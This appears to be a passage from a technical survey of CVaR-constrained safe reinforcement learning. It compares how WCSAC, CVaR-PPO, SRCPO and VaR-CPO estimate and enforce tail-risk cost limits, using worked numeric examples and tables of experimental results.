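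The gains also have to change, because the CVaR responds more strongly to the policy, which magnifies the effects of both K_P and K_I. If the slope in the clearance example were four times as large, as with the exponential costs, integral control alone would have a damping ratio of 0.06 instead of 0.25. With K_P = 0.3, the ratio in the smooth equations would be about 3 instead of 1, so the clearance would converge slowly but without oscillating. In a program that updates once per time unit, the same K_P would make the clearance diverge, because each correction would be almost five times the size of the error.

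Adjusting the gains automatically is harder with a CVaR limit. Both β and the correction in CSPO divide by the size of the cost gradient, which is estimated from only a few tail episodes. Noise makes that gradient look larger than it is, so both methods would tend to penalise the tail too little, and the integral term would have to make up the difference. If no episode's cost exceeds ν, the estimated gradient is zero and β is undefined.

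## How well do deep-learning versions hold a tail limit?

Deep-learning algorithms with a CVaR constraint tend to produce fewer very costly episodes than algorithms that limit only the mean. There is much less evidence that they keep the CVaR within a chosen limit. Several constrain an approximation that can be far below the true CVaR, and the main experiments report average costs or returns instead of the CVaR.

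### What do the algorithms actually constrain?

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) distinguishes three ways to estimate the tail. Some algorithms learn the VaR parameter ν, as Chow and colleagues do. Others use a distributional critic to estimate the whole distribution of future cost from each state, then compute a CVaR for every state and average the results. A third group assumes that an episode's total cost is Gaussian and calculates the CVaR from its mean and variance.

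An algorithm that learns ν constrains H(ν), which is never below the CVaR. Apart from sampling noise, its errors therefore make the constraint stricter than intended.

The Gaussian estimate is the mean plus k standard deviations, where k = φ(z)/(1 − α), φ is the standard normal density and z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.9, k is about 1.75. The batch of 20 episodes from the first section has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.91, so the estimate is about 7.9. That is just within the limit of 8, although the true CVaR is 10.

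Averaging state-wise CVaRs can miss the tail completely. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet on 10% of mornings, and the robot can see this at the start. It causes damage of 20 on a wet floor and 2 on a dry one. At α = 0.9, the CVaR over all episodes is 20. Once the robot has seen the floor, the damage is certain, so the state-wise CVaRs are 20 and 2, and their weighted average is 3.8, which is just the mean cost. The CVaR of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, so averaging over starting states can understate the overall CVaR but never overstate it.

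| | Batch of 20 | Wet or dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR at α = 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| H(ν), with ν at the VaR | 10 | 20 |
| Average of CVaRs over starting states | 10 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian estimate for whole episodes | 7.9 | 13.3 |

In practice, the average often includes states from the middle of episodes. The estimate for such a state leaves out costs the episode has already incurred and gives little weight to distant future costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps later has a weight below 0.01. Including these states ensures that costs late in a long episode still count, but it can also make the average too high. If a task always causes damage of 10 at its second step and γ is 0.5, the discounted cost is 5 from the first state and 10 from the second. The average is 7.5, although every episode has a discounted cost of 5.

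### Worst-case soft actor-critic

In *WCSAC* (worst-case soft actor-critic), Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) added a tail constraint to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses past experience from a replay buffer for many updates and rewards the policy for choosing its actions with some randomness. WCSAC has one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic consists of two neural networks, one for the mean of the future cost and one for its variance.

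Both networks learn from single steps. If a step has cost c and the remaining cost is C′, the total is c + γC′. The target for the mean is c plus γ times the next state's estimated mean. The target for the variance is the expected square of the total minus the square of its mean, which the algorithm can calculate from c and the next state's estimated mean and variance. For example, if a step has cost 1 and the remaining cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the undiscounted total is 1 or 11, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 61 − 36 = 25.

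From the two networks, WCSAC computes the Gaussian CVaR for each state and action:

Γ(x, a) = mean(x, a) + k × √variance(x, a).

The policy then maximises estimated reward minus λΓ, plus the bonus for randomness. The multiplier follows

λ ← λ + ζ_λ × average of (Γ − d),

where the average covers states from the replay buffer and actions that the current policy would choose in them. If the average Γ is 10 and the limit is 8, a step size of 0.05 raises λ by 0.1. This is the same integral control as in Algorithm 1 of Chow and colleagues, with Γ in place of H(ν). No VaR parameter has to catch up with the policy, but the critic does, and λ responds to its errors in the meantime.

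Yang and colleagues' definition of safety is stricter than this update. They call a policy safe only if Γ is at most d at every step. If d is 8, the robot on the wet floor violates that definition, since Γ is 20 there. But the update uses the average over starting states, which is 3.8, so λ would fall.

The Gaussian assumption can also make Γ too high. In an example from the WCSAC paper, an agent can move or stay still at each of two steps, and each move costs 1. Suppose it moves at the first step and then moves again with probability 0.9. The total cost is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At α = 0.9, Γ is about 2.43, although no episode can cost more than 2. With a limit of 2, the algorithm would raise λ even though no policy can violate the limit.

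A longer version of the work, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), replaces the Gaussian with learned quantiles. Its network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and returns the level that future cost stays below with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, the training loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the expected loss is smallest at the 90th percentile. Averaging the quantiles above α gives the CVaR for that state and action without assuming a shape for the cost distribution.

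The longer version also changes the parameterisation of λ to λ = log(1 + e^x) and learns x, which keeps λ positive without a projection. With plain gradient steps, this multiplies the change in λ by (1 − e^(−λ))², which is 0.40 at λ = 1 but only 0.0001 at λ = 0.01. λ can therefore rise very slowly after a new violation if a long safe period has driven it close to zero. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, remove part of this effect.

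Yang and colleagues found that both versions behaved safely when costs were roughly Gaussian. They report that the Gaussian version may underestimate the cost, and that the quantile version was more conservative and controlled risk better in complex environments. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* later compared the quantile version with other methods on navigation tasks, where it earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost limits. The paper's explanation is that the average of state-wise risks was lower than the risk of the whole episode. Better quantile estimates cannot correct this, because the error comes from averaging over states.

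### CVaR-PPO

CVaR-PPO is closer to the original algorithm of Chow and Ghavamzadeh. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combined that algorithm's gradients for ν and λ with a PPO update of the policy. They constrained the return instead of a separate cost, requiring the average return of the worst 1 − α share of episodes to stay above a given level, so J is the negative of the return.

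Their aim was robustness to errors in the robot's model of the world or in its sensors. They prove that when the environment's transition probabilities change, the loss of return is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × largest change in probabilities × value range.

The value range is the difference in expected return between the best state and the worst. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198, so a change of 0.01 can lower the return by up to about twice the value range. Reducing this range directly would require accurate estimates for the most extreme states. Ying and colleagues instead raise the returns of the worst episodes, which they can measure exactly.

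In each iteration, the algorithm runs N episodes and updates ν and λ as in Algorithm 1, so the change in λ is proportional to H(ν) − d. It improves the policy with PPO's usual objective and adds the tail penalty from Algorithm 1.

PPO limits how much its objective can gain from changing the policy in one update, but the tail penalty has no such limit. The penalty also applies equally to every action in the episode, so it has the same noise problem as Algorithm 1. The detailed pseudocode has the wrong sign on the PPO term and would reduce the return, so the gradients in the main text are the ones to implement.

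The most unusual feature is that the limit d changes during training. Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed limit makes little sense while returns are improving. They therefore set d to the average result of the worst K episodes in the previous iteration, and choose K/N larger than the tail share in the constraint, which makes the limit stricter than the policy's latest CVaR. In the batch of 20, with a tail share of 0.1 and K = 4, d would be (12 + 8 + 4 + 4)/4 = 7, while the CVaR is 10. If the policy stayed the same, the violation would be 3 in every iteration and λ would keep rising.

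Such a limit has no fixed saddle point unless the worst episodes all have the same return. The method works more like a tail penalty that grows until the policy improves fast enough to meet each new target. It can still be useful, but its results give little evidence about whether a multiplier can hold a limit the designer has chosen.

Ying and colleagues tested CVaR-PPO on five MuJoCo robots, with ten random seeds for each method. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation. Plain policy gradient is the basic method without PPO's improvements, and the third column is the algorithm of Chow and Ghavamzadeh with a neural-network policy:

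| Robot | Plain policy gradient | Chow and Ghavamzadeh | PPO | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 ± 0 | 7 ± 4 | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 ± 531 | 929 ± 563 | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 629 ± 229 | 597 ± 220 | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 48 ± 11 | 55 ± 19 | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 888 ± 210 | 1,039 ± 21 | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

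Most of the difference between the two CVaR methods comes from PPO. Without PPO, adding a CVaR constraint to plain policy gradient changed the return little. CVaR-PPO had a higher mean return than PPO on all five robots, but with ten seeds, only the difference on Swimmer is clearly larger than chance would produce. On Hopper, CVaR-PPO's return also varied much less between seeds than PPO's.

Ying and colleagues then tested the trained policies with changes in the robot's mass and noise in its observations. CVaR-PPO did especially well on Swimmer and Hopper. The two methods without PPO also lost little return under these disturbances, but only because their returns were low to begin with. The paper does not report any policy's CVaR, so the experiments test robustness and average return but not compliance with a tail limit.

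### Do methods without an accumulating multiplier do better?

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* proposes spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO), which replaces the running sum with two nested searches. For a given ν, the inner search looks for the best policy that keeps H(ν) within the limit. When the policy satisfies the limit, the update raises the reward while keeping the predicted cost within bounds. Otherwise, it only reduces the violation. SRCPO recalculates the balance between reward and cost at each update, so past violations do not build up.

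The outer search learns a probability distribution over values of ν, favouring those whose policies earn a high reward after a large deduction for any violation. A single network represents the policies for all these values by taking ν as an input. As in the method of Lee and colleagues, ν stays outside the exchange between policy and constraint, which avoids the duality gap. In the earlier two-policy example, the distribution should concentrate near ν = 0.

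SRCPO constrains spectral risk measures, a family that includes CVaR and others, some of which give more weight to the most extreme episodes. It converges to a globally optimal policy if the states, actions and values of ν are finite in number and it stores the policy as a table, which is a stronger guarantee than the local ones for Lagrangian methods. In one test, CVaR left a wider gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile than two alternatives did, because it weights all tail episodes equally.

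The experiments compared SRCPO with Lagrangian baselines, including CVaR-PPO and the quantile version of WCSAC, on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium and on two walking robots, one with two legs and one with four. Each robot had three limits, on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. The tail was the worst quarter of episodes, and each method was run with five seeds. SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the cost limits in every task.

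This comparison gives all methods the same nominal CVaR limit, but it has several weaknesses:

- The training curves show the average cost per step, not the CVaR. An average above the limit proves a violation, but an average below it does not prove compliance.
- The baselines estimate the tail in different ways, so the same limit is not equally strict for all of them. Reward and risk estimation therefore cannot be separated from the use of a multiplier.
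- CVaR-PPO used a learning rate of 0.05 for both ν and λ in every task, although the convergence theory requires ν to move much faster. A better choice of rates might have improved it.
- The policies and critics in the experiments did not see the accumulated cost. This made the networks comparable, but it removed the augmented state on which SRCPO's guarantee depends.

SRCPO took about ten hours to train on one navigation task, compared with about six for CVaR-PPO. The results support SRCPO as a practical method, but they do not show that the multiplier caused the baselines' weaker performance.

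A Lagrangian baseline did better in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), which proposes imitating episodes with high reward and acceptable cost. In both environments tested, PPO with a CVaR constraint earned more reward at a lower cost than PPO with a limit on the mean. The imitation method earned still more reward at the same expected cost. The tail here was the worst half of episodes, which is much easier to estimate than the worst tenth or twentieth. The imitation rule also limited the CVaR only approximately, by accepting an episode if its own cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations of the batch stayed within the limit.

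### Can a tail method avoid violations during training?

In *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) claim that their algorithm, VaR-CPO, has zero violations during training in feasible environments. VaR-CPO extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which chooses each policy update by maximising the predicted reward, subject to a limit on predicted cost and a bound on how far the policy may move. Like SRCPO, VaR-CPO does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

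VaR-CPO is designed to limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. This probability has no useful gradient when the algorithm has not yet seen an expensive episode. Tangri and Calliess therefore use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. It guarantees that the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 1 − α if

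mean + √(α/(1 − α)) × standard deviation ≤ threshold.

The multiple is 3 at α = 0.9 and about 4.4 at α = 0.95.

The left-hand side is also an upper bound on the CVaR. If the tail episodes' mean cost is t above the overall mean, the other episodes' mean cost must be t(1 − α)/α below it. The variance is then at least t²(1 − α)/α, so t cannot exceed √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations. For the batch of 20, the bound is 4.6 + 3 × 1.91, or about 10.3, and the CVaR is 10. Unlike the Gaussian estimate, this bound is never too low when the mean and variance are accurate.

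To estimate the variance, the algorithm adds the accumulated cost to the state, which lets it compute the square of the total cost step by step. Each new cost c adds c² plus 2c times the cost so far. For example, costs of 3 and then 2 add 9 and 4 + 12, which sum to 25, or (3 + 2)². A critic can learn this sum in the same way as an ordinary cost.

Tangri and Calliess compared VaR-CPO with PPO, CPO and CVaR-PPO in two environments, using five seeds. In the first, an agent crosses a frozen lake, and the 95th percentile of its total cost must not exceed 15. Each snow tile costs 2. Each ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which has a 10% chance of happening, so the mean cost is 1.5. A route over six snow tiles always costs 12, which is within the limit. A route over six ice tiles costs only 9 on average, but it breaks the limit because it has an 11% chance of at least two slips,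 which bring the total to 23 or more.

PPO and CPO chose the ice. This was expected for CPO because it limited the mean cost, so the comparison doesn't test how well it would have enforced a tail limit. CVaR-PPO satisfied the limit on average but still had some violations. Only VaR-CPO moved entirely to the snow.

In the second environment, a four-legged robot has to run forwards with at most a 10% probability of exhausting its battery. The three methods pursued this safety goal through different constraints. CPO received a cost of 1 when the battery ran out and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost equalled the probability of running out. CVaR-PPO limited the CVaR of energy use, which is stricter than the corresponding VaR limit.

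With a battery of 500 units, the initial policies were already safe, and VaR-CPO never exhausted the battery, probably because the safety margin was large. If energy use were Gaussian, a margin of 3 standard deviations would mean failure in about 0.13% of episodes, far below the permitted 10%. The absence of failures therefore shows that the constraint is cautious, but doesn't show how accurately the algorithm meets its target.

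With a battery of 50 units, the initial policies were unsafe, so every method violated the limit at first. Only VaR-CPO brought energy use under control while still running competitively. CPO and CVaR-PPO struggled to find rewarding behaviour within the limit.

The theoretical guarantee is too weak to explain the clean training runs. It bounds the violation of the Chebyshev constraint after each update, but the bound contains the factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted change in the policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 1,400.

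All methods had the same amount of experience and similar networks. Tangri and Calliess tuned them by hand, leaving out any setting that would change the VaR objective. They do not report how many settings they tried for each method, so it is hard to verify that the methods were tuned equally. The results are good evidence that a conservative constraint can prevent failures when training starts from a safe policy, but weaker evidence against Lagrangian methods, which could also use the Chebyshev bound.

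### Does a constraint preserve the signal from good episodes?

An algorithm that optimises only the CVaR ignores good episodes, as Greenberg and colleagues showed. CVaR-PPO, like Algorithm 1, is less exposed to this problem because every episode's return enters its policy update. An extra unit of return counts once in an episode outside the tail. In a tail episode, it counts 1 + λ/(1 − α) times. At α = 0.9, the relative weights are:

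| | Weight outside the tail | Weight in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 11 |
| λ = 10 | 1 | 101 |
| CVaR objective alone | 0 | 10 |

The vanishing signal therefore affects a constraint less while λ is moderate, and not at all when λ is zero. As λ grows, the update approaches pure CVaR optimisation. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ does not prevent this, because the ratio between the two weights stays the same. This is a particular concern for CVaR-PPO, because its moving limit can keep λ rising throughout training.

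The signal about the constraint itself can still vanish at a tail barrier, as with the earlier untrained policy, whose episodes cost either 4 or 12. Suppose a single decision determines the cost, and the good action leads to 4. At α = 0.9, the approximations used in deep learning behave differently from the true CVaR:

| Share of good actions | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate for whole episodes | Average of CVaRs by action |
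|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 12 | 14.7 | 11.6 |
| 25% | 12 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 12 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 8 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The Gaussian estimate at first rises when it should fall, because a few good episodes increase the variance by more than they reduce the mean. The penalty therefore discourages the good action until the robot chooses it about a quarter of the time. After that, the estimate falls and gives a useful signal.

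WCSAC uses the average of the actions' CVaRs, which falls steadily from the start. Its critic compares the two actions directly, with estimates of 4 for one and 12 for the other. But with a limit of 8, the average complies once the robot chooses the good action half the time, even though the true CVaR is still 12. The averaging therefore gives WCSAC a strong learning signal but also lets a policy that exceeds the tail limit count as compliant.

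VaR-CPO avoids the first problem by temporarily limiting the mean cost when it is above the threshold. It does this in place of applying the Chebyshev bound, which is also based on the mean and variance and so can also discourage the first good episodes. With a threshold of 8, it would limit the mean until half the actions were good, after which further good actions also improve the Chebyshev constraint. Greenberg and colleagues' gradual narrowing of the tail has a similar effect. WCSAC could likewise start from its average of state-wise risks, but it would have to switch to a measure of whole-episode cost before λ could enforce the intended limit.
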